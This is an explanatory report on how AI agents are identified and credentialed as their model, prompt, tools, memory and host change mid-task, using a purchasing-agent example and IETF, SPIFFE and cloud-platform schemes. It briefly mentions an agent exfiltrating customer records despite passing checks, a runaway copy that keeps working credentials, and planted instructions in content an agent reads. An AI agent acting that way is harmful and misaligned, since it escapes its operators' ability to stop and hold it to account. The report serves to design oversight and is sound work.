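# What counts as the same AI agent when its configuration changes during a task

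## What an AI agent consists of and what changes while it works

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts through tools until a task ends. Companies use agents to write software, file expenses and order goods. For most of these jobs, an agent needs access to systems that belong to someone else, such as a payment service or a supplier's ordering system. The owners want to know who is asking for access, so the agent has a name and some proof of it.

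While it works, an AI agent can gain tools, rewrite its own notes, receive new instructions, move to a different language model and start other agents to help it. Its name and proof of identity usually stay the same. It can therefore be unclear whether the agent now at work is the one that somebody approved, which matters to the service that takes its orders, the company that must answer for them and whoever has to switch the agent off.

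### The agent loop

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, breaks an agent's work into six steps. A user or another program makes a request. The agent sends the model all the relevant material it has: the request, its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier actions. The model's reply indicates which tool to use. The agent calls that tool, and the tool returns a result. The agent adds the result to its material and goes back to the model. This repeats until the model or the program's own logic ends the task, and the agent then reports back.

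Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in a commercial product, OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The model only produces text. When that text includes a request to run a command, the program around the model, called the harness, runs the command and appends the output to the prompt. The harness then sends the whole prompt, including the full conversation history, back to the model, because Codex does not rely on OpenAI's servers to store the conversation between requests. One turn can involve hundreds of tool calls.

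So only the text that the harness keeps and resends carries over from one step to the next. If someone swaps the model between two calls, the new model receives the old model's history and continues the task from there. Once the history grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter, partly encrypted substitute and continues from that.

### The parts of a configuration

An agent's configuration is everything that shapes its actions at a given moment. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) mentions and rejects a common shorthand that equates an agent with a model plus a harness. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists four components in its essay on trustworthy agents: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. A finer division makes changes easier to follow, because different people control different pieces.

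The model is the trained network that produces the replies. The operator (whoever sets up and runs the agent) usually picks it by name, but the provider decides which model that name refers to. Google switches its names ending in "latest" to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email, while its "stable" names usually keep the same model. The model can also change within a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety filter on one Claude model declines a request, a customer who has opted in can get the answer from a different Claude model. For about an hour afterwards, further requests in that conversation may go straight to the substitute. The reply includes the name of the model that produced it, and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, records that name for each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

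The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions. An operator can change it with one call to Anthropic's service, as Anthropic shows in a tutorial on prompt versions. The tutorial warns that the service has no built-in approval step and accepts the call from any key in the customer's workspace. Users who refer to the agent by its ID alone get the new prompt the next time they start a session. The original prompt stays fixed during a running session, although on some models the operator can append further instructions.

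A tool consists of a definition and the code that does the work, which often runs on a supplier's server. The model never sees the code. It decides when and how to use the tool by reading the definition, which contains a name, a description and a list of inputs. One of Bolin's sample tools has a name that refers to weather forecasts and a description that refers to weather alerts, and a model has only that text to indicate what the tool does. Many suppliers connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a supplier's server announce a changed list of tools during a conversation. The operator can also change the list. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes an agent as a stored set of choices with a permanent ID and a version number that rises with each edit. However, Anthropic's *Session operations* says a customer can replace a running session's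 tools without creating a new version, so two sessions with the same ID and version can have different tools.

Sometimes the agent chooses its own configuration. In *ToolSelf* (2026), a research system, a model writes the configuration for the next stage during the task. It sets the next sub-goal and a strategy, and it picks from the available tools, under instructions to include only those the sub-goal requires.

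Memory consists of notes that outlast a single conversation. The agent writes most of them, but others may write some too. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can share and write to at the same time, with a log of which agent and session each note came from. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes another Anthropic feature, a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and reorganises the notes, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the changes.

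Permissions, set by operators and users, determine which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which the harness blocks. They do not always cover every tool the agent uses. Codex, for example, restricts its own command-line tool to certain folders and network connections, but tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of the job, each with its own configuration.

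The last part is the host machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company separated the harness from the session log and from the sandbox, the closed-off space where the model's code runs. Nothing in the harness has to survive a crash, because a new harness can read the log and resume from the last recorded event.

An agent's capability set consists of its model, tools and permissions, which determine what actions it can take. Its context consists of the conversation, the texts it retrieves and its memory, which influence its choice among those actions. The system prompt also influences this choice. A tool's description is hard to classify because it belongs to the tool but acts on the model as text. Attackers can affect several of these parts, most easily by planting instructions in something the agent will read.

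### A purchasing agent's morning

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy packaging material. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, the organisation it acts for. The agent starts at 09:00 under the name purchasing-01. Its credential is valid for one hour, and it has one tool for searching for suppliers and another for reading invoices. The agent then goes through seven changes as it works.

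| Time | Change | Who makes it | Part affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:06 | After reading a supplier's page, the agent writes a note to memory | The agent, on the strength of someone else's text | Memory |
| 09:14 | The invoice tool's supplier alters the tool's description | Tool supplier | Tool definition |
| 09:21 | The agent adds a payment tool | The agent | Tools |
| 09:30 | The operator edits the prompt | Operator | System prompt |
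| 09:38 | The provider moves the agent to a new model version | Model provider | Model |
| 09:45 | The agent starts a sub-agent to compare prices | The agent | Sub-agents |
| 09:52 | The agent restarts on another machine and resumes from its log | Operator or hosting company | Host machine |

These changes could all be harmless. The note might record a genuine discount for early payment, and the new description might correct a spelling mistake. But by 09:52 every part of the configuration except the permissions has changed at least once. The agent is still named purchasing-01, and its credential from 09:00 is valid for another eight minutes.

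### Names, proofs and permissions

The name purchasing-01 is an identifier that any program could claim, so the name alone does not prove a program's identity. Proving identity requires cryptography, mainly two basic operations.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however long the input is, and in practice changing even one comma gives a different result. If the manufacturer stored a hash of the system prompt at 09:00 and computed it again after 09:30, the two would not match. The mismatch would show that the prompt had changed, but not whether the edit mattered.

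A digital signature shows who issued a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for one message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that message.

A public key doesn't show whose it is, so an authority signs a certificate, a short document that ties the key to an identifier until a stated time. The agent's program can then prove that the identifier is its own by signing something with the matching private key. An access token records permission. Under OAuth, a widespread standard for granting limited access to an account, a server issues the token, often after a user has approved the request. Kasselman and colleagues write that these tokens commonly identify the agent, the person or system it acts for, the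 service that should accept the token and the range of permitted actions. Certificates and access tokens are both credentials, signed statements that tie an identifier or a permission to its holder.

The distinction between certificate and token follows the older one between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines whether that party may do what it asks. Suppose the payment service has a rule that purchasing-01 may pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros. When the agent first uses its payment tool, the service authenticates the agent by checking its certificate, then applies the rule to determine whether the payment is authorised. The service is the relying party, the one that must decide whether to trust an agent's request. It has no access to the agent's prompt or to the note in the agent's memory.

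A new model or prompt leaves an agent's credentials unchanged, largely because of where they are kept. The IETF draft treats an agent as a workload, a running piece of software with its own identifier and credentials, and forbids giving the language model access to those credentials because planted text might trick it into disclosing them. Anthropic's hosted service also keeps them from the harness. A separate relay takes a token tied to the session, fetches the real credential from a vault and makes the call. Both designs are sensible precautions against theft, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the result as authentication of the container and not of the content. Many organisations don't even give each agent its own credentials. The paper cites figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as independent holders of an identity, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.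 With a shared key, purchasing-01 would be indistinguishable from anything else that used it.

### What identity is for

Whether the agent at 09:55 is the same as the one at 09:00 depends on why someone asks. The main reasons are to decide what the agent may access, to attribute actions to it, to stop it and to predict its behaviour.

For access, the addition of the payment tool matters most. Whoever approved purchasing-01 at 09:00 approved an agent that could only search and read. By 09:21 it can also spend money, but the payment service's rule refers only to the agent's name, so it applies the same way before and after the change. The restart matters much less for access, unless the service accepts requests only from particular machines.

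Attribution involves asking both whom the agent was acting for and what caused its action. If the agent pays the wrong invoice at 09:55, its principal is still the manufacturer, as it was at 09:00 before the seven changes. Finding the cause is harder. An investigator would want to know which model version was running and whether the 09:06 note played a part. If the sub-agent used its parent's credential, the investigator could not tell from the payment service's log which of the two made the payment.

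To stop the agent, the operator has to reach everything that is still running. The prompt's wording doesn't affect this, but the restart may be critical. If the first machine had only lost its connection, two copies could now be running under one name, and shutting down one would leave the other buying. Blocking new sessions isn't enough either. When a customer archives an agent on Anthropic's platform, no new session can use it, but existing sessions continue.

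Prediction is the most demanding of the four, since almost any part of the configuration can affect behaviour. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, cites an early demonstration in which the score of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on a set of programming tasks rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when researchers placed the same model in an iterative loop. Liu concludes that anyone who evaluates an agent should test the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and loop. Even with a full description of these, no one could be sure what purchasing-01 will do next, because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a model can give different outputs for identical inputs. Still, someone who tested the agent last week has good reason to test it again after the model version changed at 09:38. An operator who needs to shut the agent down can ignore the new version.

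## Competing tests for whether it is still the same agent

Anyone who builds a system for naming agents has to decide when a changed agent keeps its name and when it needs a new one. Engineers have used at least five tests. Some identify an agent by the running software or the key it holds, some by its whole configuration, and some only by what it is able to do. Cloud companies mostly rely on their own records, and a few researchers compare behaviour. These tests give different results for purchasing-01 from 09:06 onwards.

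### The same software or the same key

The simplest test treats an agent as a running program, so Purchasing-01 is the process that started at 09:00 and lasts until that process stops. A payment service can apply much the same test remotely by checking a key. If whoever signs a request at 09:55 holds the private key from 09:00, the service can assume it is dealing with the same program. Standards for naming workloads, such as SPIFFE, also base identity on the software.

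The case for this test is strongest when something has gone wrong. McGuinness, in *Client instances are actors not new clients*, imagines a vendor's planning agent that sends 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The token is valid, a user, Alice, has approved the access, and every check passes. The customer's log records the agent's name and Alice's, but not which of the vendor's thousands of running copies made the call, so the customer may have to shut off the whole product to stop one copy.

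In OAuth, a program that asks for access has a client identifier, which its owner registers with the server that issues tokens. OAuth has never been strict about whether that identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The groups responsible for OAuth and for workload identity discussed the question in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes the discussion and also asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent that another agent has started. She reports no decision. Notes from an OAuth meeting in June, published by the IETF (2026), already list an instance identifier as separate from a class identifier.

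One fix would be to register every running copy as a separate client. McGuinness calculates that 1,000 agents, each starting five short-lived sub-agents a day, would produce about 1.8 million registrations a year, and services could no longer identify the application that somebody had approved. His alternative, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), is a draft standard that the IETF has not adopted. It keeps one client identifier for the platform and adds a second for each instance, meaning one session, task or runtime. An attester, usually the platform, issues this second identifier and must keep it stable for as long as the instance lasts. The attester may not derive it from a key, because keys are "binding material, not identity". A program could therefore replace its key and remain the same instance.

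The draft also lets the attester state which main model the instance uses. If that model changes, the attester must issue fresh evidence before the instance can obtain another token. Purchasing-01 would keep its instance identifier at 09:38 and could continue using its existing token until 10:00.

### The same configuration or the same capabilities

A stricter test counts an agent as the same only if its whole configuration is the same. A good argument for this test is that any part left out of the comparison may be the one that matters. A hash makes the comparison fast and exact.

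A developer who writes as mdproctor considered this approach for a system in which agents build up a reputation, citing BAID, a research project that anchors an agent's identity in its program file. The developer rejected it because memory files change by design after every session, so the agent would get a new hash each time and never accumulate a reputation. In the finished system, the hash is an optional record for spotting drift.

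The capability test compares only the model, tools and permissions. This is closer to what a person has in mind when approving an agent. Whoever approved purchasing-01 would care more about an added payment tool than an added note on discounts. Some proposals turn the capability set into a certificate, so that changing a tool invalidates the certificate.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, make a similar distinction between slow-changing attributes and runtime state, and check both. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a permanent name that its controller registers on a blockchain without needing a central authority. Signed statements attached to that name describe the agent's slow-changing attributes, including its model and tools. Before signing, an issuer tests these claims by looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in text from the claimed model and by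 sending trial queries to each tool. Runtime state is everything that changes during work: the context, the workload, and whether a tool is currently available. When two agents meet, the other party can check this state by setting a small task that requires particular tools and timing the reply, or by comparing a hash of the conversation so far with the agent's own hash.

These checks would catch an agent that had crashed and lost track of a negotiation. They would be less useful to a supplier dealing with purchasing-01, because two supposedly static attributes changed within the hour. After 09:38 the signed statement about the model would be out of date, but its signature would still verify. The trial task can show that an agent has a tool, but not that it lacks tools nobody thought to ask about. Comparing conversations wouldn't reveal the 09:06 note, because the supplier has no copy of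 the agent's memory.

An earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), gives an identifier to each instance, which is roughly one chat session between a user and an AI system. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, and it links to safety documents and past incidents. It is partly modelled on aircraft tail numbers, which lead to an aircraft's maintenance history and to information about its type. The system part should change if the underlying model changes or if someone fine-tunes it (trains it further). A session that a user saves and reloads keeps its identifier, because old incidents may still help to explain its behaviour.

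After 09:38, Purchasing-01's identifier would thus have a new first half and its old second half, which is more informative than one fixed name. But someone has to keep the linked information current. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's safety document. Users can also escape a bad history by pasting an old conversation into a new session. The paper recommends only limited trials, mainly where AI systems move money or contact people.

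### An unbroken record

A company can replace its entire staff and remain the same company because an official register still lists it. Similarly, under the registry test, an agent remains purchasing-01 as long as its owner, or a registry the owner uses, continues to record it as purchasing-01. The large cloud platforms have built their systems in roughly this way.

Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes an identity based on the ID of the hosted resource in which the agent runs, so an owner can change the agent's code and configuration without changing its identity. Google automatically renews the agent's certificate, and each certificate is valid for 24 hours. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, an administrator can create an identity and set its permissions before a developer adds any code. If someone deletes an agent and deploys a replacement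 with the same name, code and configuration, the replacement gets a new identity and none of the old permissions.

In Microsoft's directory, Entra, each agent has a permanent object ID and a display name that can be changed. It may also have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. Microsoft creates each agent identity from a blueprint, a template for agents of one kind, so a company might have one sales-assistant blueprint and separate agents for North and South America. The blueprint and each agent have their own identifiers. The blueprint holds the credentials, and an administrator who disables it stops all its agents from authenticating. The properties that Microsoft lists as common to a blueprint's agents include a description, roles and a verified publisher. Neither that list nor the one for individual agents includes the model, the prompt or the memory.

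Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also gives only basic details as examples of what its agent directory stores: a name, a resource number, return addresses and the dates of creation and last update. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for registering AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, stores more information, including the base model, its version and the responsible human operator in every record.

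*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for a permanent record. It addresses logins that succeed for the wrong agent. An attacker who attaches a new key to someone else's record can produce valid signatures, and the system will attribute the attacker's actions to the victim. The design gives every person and every long-lived agent one permanent record, to which keys, accounts, client programs and sessions can be added and removed. Under two of its ten rules, changing a credential or a client program does not replace the identity. Nobody may reuse a retired agent's identifier, and later edits to the record must not change who is held responsible for past actions.

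Wang and colleagues also separate being the same agent from deserving the same trust. When an agent moves to a new machine, it keeps its identity, but whether an earlier login still counts depends on the rules for that login. Purchasing-01 could keep its name at 09:52 and still have to authenticate again. This addresses a common worry that permanent names automatically carry old trust forward. But it helps only if a change prompts somebody to look again, and the paper's table of such changes covers credentials, sessions and machines, with no row for a new tool, an edited prompt or a memory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that continuity of identity is not continuity of mind or behaviour. The published software also doesn't fully follow the design yet. It passed all 61 active checks, but nine others remained unmet, and some log entries still pointed to a user account instead of the permanent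 entry.

Zhenyu Zhao and Roy Zhao put more of the agent into the record. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, an agent consists of an identity record *I*, a memory *M* and a "body" *B*, which includes its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness and host machine are replaceable, and so are the chat channels through which people reach it. If *v* stands for a version, a plain move from time *t* to time *t*+1 has to satisfy three conditions:

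- *v_I*(*t*+1) = *v_I*(*t*)
- *v_B*(*t*+1) = *v_B*(*t*)
- *v_M*(*t*) ≤ *v_M*(*t*+1)

The sign in the last line means the new memory must derive from the old one through traceable steps. Memory may grow, but nobody may silently reset it. An owner can also change the identity record or the body, but must authorise that step separately.

Under these conditions, the 09:06 note is ordinary growth and the new model at 09:38 does not change the agent's identity. Tools, however, belong to the body, and Zhao and Zhao write that a gain in capability should require authorisation. If purchasing-01 added the payment tool without approval, its record has a break at 09:21.

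Zhao and Zhao tried the scheme on a working agent. They moved the agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, replaced Codex and an OpenAI model with Claude Code and a Claude model, and switched its chat channel from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory, body version and 22 old task numbers all survived. In a later supervised series, five simple arithmetic tasks moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back, and each finished on the first attempt. Zhao and Zhao claim only that the record survived, not that the agent behaved the same afterwards.

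mdproctor has the most practical rule for how much an agent can change before it needs a new record. Each agent has a name such as "claude:tarkus-reviewer@v1", made up of a model family, a role and a version. The developer raises the version only when the agent should have to earn its reputation again, for example after it gains a new power to make decisions. Edits to prompts and memory don't qualify. A new version starts at a neutral trust score of 0.5 and inherits nothing, because any inherited fraction would be arbitrary. Under this rule, Purchasing-01 would probably become v2 when it gained the power to spend money.

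All these registries identify agents clearly because a person or a rule has decided in advance what counts as the same agent. Owners can exploit this by deleting an agent with a bad record and deploying an identical one under a new identity, or by putting a quite different agent behind a name with a good record.

### Similar behaviour, or no identity at all

Under a behavioural test, purchasing-01 stays the same agent as long as it buys, negotiates and refuses in recognisably the same way. The test's main attraction is that a customer who has never seen the agent's configuration can still notice a change in how it acts. The test also doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung come close to this view. Wang and colleagues summarise their notion of AI identity as a persistent relation between the agent someone has declared and the behaviour others observe.

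Zhao and Zhao regard behaviour as important to measure but unreliable for identifying an agent. Two models working from the same record can differ in wording and competence, and a copied agent may behave exactly like the original. The copy would then pass a behavioural test, so the test can't prevent it from claiming to be the only one.

Some purposes may not require establishing whether an agent is still the same. Suppose the manufacturer issues a permission to pay one invoice of 1,200 euros to one supplier before noon. The payment service can check the amount, the supplier, the time and whether the permission has already been used, without identifying the model or prompt behind the request. Wang and colleagues mention a proposal, AIP, that ties permissions to single calls in roughly this way. Flanagan argues more generally that a service may not need to identify an agent at all. She also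 warns that identifiers that let services link an agent's activities can expose the private affairs of the person using it.

A narrow permission limits the damage an agent can do, and I think that makes it the safest choice for payments.

It doesn't help an operator who has to find and stop the program. It also gives an investigator little to go on when the agent makes a bad choice within its limits, even though Flanagan's main reason for identifying agents is to settle liability after something goes wrong.

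### The purchasing agent under each test

Each row below compares purchasing-01 just before a change with purchasing-01 just after it.

| Change | Running software | Configuration | Capability set | Owner's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:06 memory note | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| 09:14 tool description | Same | Different | Depends on whether descriptions count | Same |
| 09:21 payment tool | Same | Different | Different | Depends on the registry |
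| 09:30 prompt edit | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| 09:38 new model version | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| 09:45 sub-agent | Same | Different | Same | Same, with a separate entry for the sub-agent |
| 09:52 restart elsewhere | Different | Different | Same | Same |

By 09:55 the manufacturer has had eight agents if it counts by configuration and two if it counts by running software. The capability test gives three, or four if a tool's description counts as part of the tool. Most registries would list one, while mdproctor's rule would probably give two. Checking the key can also give a different answer from checking the software at 09:52. If the operator moves the private key to the new machine, a service that checks only the key will not detect the change.

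The table has no column for similar behaviour because a list of changes doesn't show how the agent would behave, and someone would have to run it to find out. The 09:06 note might lead the agent to place every later order with one supplier, while switching to the new model might not change what it buys.

### Chains, small steps and copies

Exact equality is transitive. If the configuration at 09:00 equals the one at 09:03, and that equals the one at 09:05, then the first and last are equal too, so a service can check each step without going back to the start. But the first write to memory changes the configuration, and the test fails. The operator can avoid this by leaving memory out of the hash used for the comparison, but then the test won't detect a note planted there. Someone still has to judge which parts of the configuration to include in the hash.

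A similarity test is less strict, but an agent can pass it after every change and still end up too different from the original to pass. Suppose the manufacturer tests purchasing-01 on 100 standard purchases and accepts any change that alters no more than five decisions. All seven changes could pass, yet the agent at 09:55 could decide 35 of the 100 cases differently from the agent at 09:00.

The manufacturer could instead compare every version with the one from 09:00. That would cap the total drift at five decisions, although two later versions that both pass could differ from each other in ten. An agent that keeps improving will also eventually fail this comparison. Someone then has to approve a new baseline, and drift can start again.

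Even a careful registry has trouble with copies. If the first machine was still running after the 09:52 restart, both copies would have the same memory and history, and equal claims to be purchasing-01. They can't both be that one agent, since they could pay the same invoice twice. Zhao and Zhao conclude that a stable name isn't enough and that only one copy may have the authority to continue. In their system, the operator locks the old copy before saving its state, and a number called the epoch rises at each handover. The software rejects actions that carry an old number. The operator chooses which copy is the real successor, because nothing about the copies themselves determines it.

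This protection works only among programs that respect the lock. Outside services such as Slack do not check the epoch, and Zhao and Zhao's guarantees do not cover a runaway copy with working credentials. To stop such a copy, the service would have to act or someone would have to withdraw the copy's credentials.

Chan and colleagues consider a related case, in which a user continues a conversation from two alternative replies. They give each branch its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor, without choosing either as the continuation of the original. An investigator can then trace the history, but the payment service must decide which branch, if either, may still pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros.

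## How a running agent is named and certified

When a payment service receives a request from purchasing-01, it needs a way to check that purchasing-01 really sent it. Companies had this problem with ordinary software long before AI agents. A large online shop may run hundreds of programs that call one another, and its operators start, stop and move copies of them all day. If each program proves its identity with a stored password, someone has to put that password on the machine, and anyone who finds it there can impersonate the program.

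SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that replaces stored passwords with short-lived certificates. A program gets its certificate only after it starts and passes some checks. SPIRE is free software that runs those checks and issues the certificates. Engineers designed both for conventional programs, and some of the main proposals for naming AI agents now build on them.

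### How SPIRE issues a certificate

A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address. Purchasing-01's could be `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/purchasing-01`. The first part, manufacturer.example, names the trust domain, which is all the systems that rely on the same certificate authority. The manufacturer chooses the rest.

Before the agent starts, an administrator registers this identifier with a central SPIRE server and lists the properties a program must have to receive it. SPIRE calls these properties selectors. If the manufacturer uses Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines, the list for purchasing-01 might look like this:

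| Selector | What the program must do to match |
|---|---|
| `unix:uid:1001` | Run under user account number 1001 |
| `k8s:ns:purchasing` | Run in the part of the Kubernetes system set aside for purchasing |
| `k8s:sa:purchasing-agent` | Use the service account (an account for software) named purchasing-agent |
| `k8s:container-image:registry.example/buyer@sha256:7c1e…` | Start from one exact container image |

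A container image is a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The long number after "sha256" is the image digest, a hash of the whole package.

SPIRE starts by checking the machine. A helper program on each machine sends the server evidence of where it is running, such as a signed document from the cloud provider that identifies the virtual machine. (SPIRE calls this helper an agent, but it is not an AI agent.) If the server verifies the evidence, it gives the helper a certificate and the list of identifiers that programs on that machine may receive.

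The helper next checks the program. When purchasing-01 starts at 09:00, it connects to the helper and requests an identity. It doesn't need a password, because the operating system identifies the connecting process to the helper. The helper then looks up that process's user account and gets its service account and image digest from Kubernetes. The process must match every selector in the registered list.

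If it does, the helper creates a private key, the server signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to the identifier, and the helper gives the key and certificate to purchasing-01. The certificate is valid for an hour by default. About halfway through, the helper gets a new certificate with a new key, and the program keeps running.

Renewal doesn't necessarily repeat the check on the program. The helper examines a program when it connects, and the program usually keeps that connection open to receive new certificates. Purchasing-01 could therefore keep receiving certificates all afternoon based on what the helper found at 09:00. An administrator can stop this by deleting the registration, but editing a prompt doesn't cause SPIRE to delete it.

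### When copies share a name

Any program that matches the selectors gets the identifier. If the manufacturer starts twenty copies of its purchasing agent from the same image, under the same accounts, all twenty get the identifier `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/purchasing-01`. Copies on different machines have different keys, but those on the same machine may share a key, because the helper keeps one certificate for each registration and gives it to every program that matches.

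Sharing a name is convenient for web servers, since it makes no difference which copy answers a customer. But copies of an AI agent can become different within minutes as each one reads different pages and writes different notes. If the first machine is still running after the restart at 09:52, both copies can hold valid certificates for the same identifier. A payment service that records key fingerprints could tell them apart, but a spending rule that refers to the identifier applies to both.

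An operator can use narrower selectors. Kubernetes gives each running unit its own ID, so the manufacturer could register every copy separately, but this would require many more registrations. It could also register one name for the old image and another for the new one, so the agent's name would change with its code. SPIRE enforces the grouping the administrator chooses.

### The identifier, the identity token and the proof token

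SPIFFE works best inside one organisation or among partners who have agreed to trust each other's certificate authorities. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is writing standards for software that works across several clouds and companies. Potaroo's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* collects the group's abstracts and its charter. A WIMSE identifier names one workload within a trust domain, and SPIFFE identifiers are one kind. The charter defines a workload as "a running instance of software", which leaves some doubt about whether twenty copies are one workload or twenty. By July 2026 the group's editors had added text to its architecture document on the difference between a workload and a workload instance, according to the IETF's meeting notes.

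The workload identity token is a signed statement that ties the identifier to a public key. It works like a certificate, but a program can send it inside a message. On its own, it would be as easy to steal as a password, since anyone who found a copy in a log could reuse it. WIMSE therefore pairs it with a proof token, which the agent creates anew each time.

Suppose purchasing-01 has to pay an invoice at 09:55. It creates a proof token by writing a short statement and signing it with its private key. The statement contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the agent's identity token. The payment service checks the authority's signature on the identity token, reads the public key from it, and uses that key to check the signature on the proof token. It then confirms that the hash matches the identity token, that the statement is addressed to the payment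 service and hasn't expired, and that the number hasn't been used before. A thief who has copied the identity token can't produce a valid proof token without the private key. Kasselman and colleagues add that a proof token may also contain the hash of another token that describes the particular transaction.

A simpler method is for both programs to present certificates when they open an encrypted connection. This works well unless a relay sits between them, because the relay closes the agent's connection and opens its own to the payment service, which then no longer sees the agent's certificate. A proof token passes through the relay intact, but it is separate from the connection, so an attacker who intercepts one may try to replay it. The token has an expiry time and a unique number for this reason.

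Neither token has to contain anything about the agent's model, prompt or tools. The group's charter rules out defining "static software identities and provenance", which would include a list of a program's components, but it allows tokens to carry such a list as extra context. The manufacturer could attach a description of purchasing-01's parts to its identity token, but would need to use a format defined elsewhere.

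### The IETF draft on AI agents

Kasselman and colleagues apply this machinery to AI agents in their draft. They call the arrangement an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), meaning a set of functions rather than a product. The first version, published in March 2026, had four authors, from AWS and the security companies Defakto Security, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Authors from OpenAI and Okta joined later. In the abstract, they first proposed "a model" for agent authentication, but in the June version they propose "best practices". The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft, which means it has taken over the text and will keep revising it. The IETF record for the original draft, last updated on 9 September, lists its replacement as draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

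In the July version, the last before adoption, AIMS has eight parts. From the bottom up, they are identifiers, credentials, the process of supplying them, authentication, authorisation, monitoring, a written policy, and checks that the system complies with that policy. Each part depends on the ones below it, so an error in the identifier affects all the others.

An agent in this scheme must have exactly one WIMSE identifier and a credential that cryptographically ties that identifier to the agent. The credential must expire and should be short-lived. Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys, the long passwords that many developers give their agents, because they don't establish who is using them and are hard to replace. They recommend protecting private keys with special hardware where it is available, but don't require it. An agent that must use an older system may exchange its main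 credential for one that the system accepts.

The identifier is supposed to stay stable "for the lifetime of the workload identity", because access rules and audit records refer to it. The draft has no rule about which changes to an agent end that lifetime. A manufacturer could treat purchasing-01 as a new workload once it can spend money, or as the same one for years, and follow the draft either way.

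The system accounts for changes to the agent through "posture assessment", an evaluation of the agent, its software and its surroundings each time the system issues or renews a credential. The evidence may include measurements of the software, records of where the software came from, signed evidence from the hardware, statements by the operator and "configuration state", which could cover the prompt and the tool list. A low-risk agent might need only one of these signals, while a riskier one might need several.

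The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, how long the credential lasts, what attributes it contains and which identifier it names. For example, the manufacturer could write a rule that gives the agent a five-minute certificate once it has a payment tool, or renames it `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/payer`. The payment service could then apply a different spending limit to the new name.

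Kasselman and colleagues don't require a particular method of assessment or format for the evidence. One company might compare every line of the prompt with an approved copy while another checks only the user account, and both could issue a valid certificate in the same format. The certificate can include details of the assessment, but this is optional. Without them, a supplier in another company couldn't tell how thorough the assessment was.

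The draft also covers permission for a task that grows. It expects someone to work out what access a task needs before the agent requests it, but doesn't specify how. If purchasing-01 adds a payment tool at 09:21 and an employee clicks "allow" in a chat window, that click doesn't count as authorisation until the server that issues access tokens has approved the request. The draft acknowledges that the existing protocol for asking a user to confirm doesn't work well partway through a task.

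### What the checks would catch during the morning

The table compares the SPIRE selectors listed earlier with a stricter posture assessment in which the manufacturer also examines the agent's configuration.

| Change | The SPIRE selectors | An assessment that includes configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 09:06 memory note | Miss it | Catches it only if memory is included |
| 09:14 tool description | Miss it | Catches it if the assessor downloads the description again |
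| 09:21 payment tool | Miss it if the agent loads its tool list while running | Catches it |
| 09:30 prompt edit | Miss it if the prompt is stored outside the image | Catches it |
| 09:38 new model version | Miss it | Catches it only if the provider reveals the version |
| 09:45 sub-agent | Miss it if the sub-agent runs inside the same program | Catches it if the harness reports its sub-agents |
| 09:52 restart elsewhere | Check the new machine and program, then issue the same identifier | Catches it |

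The image digest is the strictest selector in the list. If a developer changes one line of the agent's code and builds a new image, the digest changes. A copy started from the new image then gets no certificate until an administrator updates the registration. A registration that uses an image's label, such as "latest", is less strict, because a developer can attach the same label to a different image.

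But the digest covers only what is inside the image. The prompt, the invoice tool and the model are often kept elsewhere, so changing them doesn't change the digest. The manufacturer could put the prompt and the tool list in the image, so that each edit to them would require a new image and a new registration. An administrator could then approve each edit, but routine corrections would take longer. This wouldn't help when the supplier changes the tool's description or the provider changes the model.

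The sub-agent is a borderline case. If the harness starts it as a separate program, SPIRE checks it separately and may give it its own identifier. If it is another series of calls to the model within the same process, the operating system treats both agents as one program, and both can use the same certificate.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

Even a thorough assessment takes place only at certain times. If the manufacturer examines the configuration only at each renewal, once every *T* minutes, a change can go undetected for up to *T* minutes. If the change is equally likely to occur at any moment, the average delay is *T*/2.

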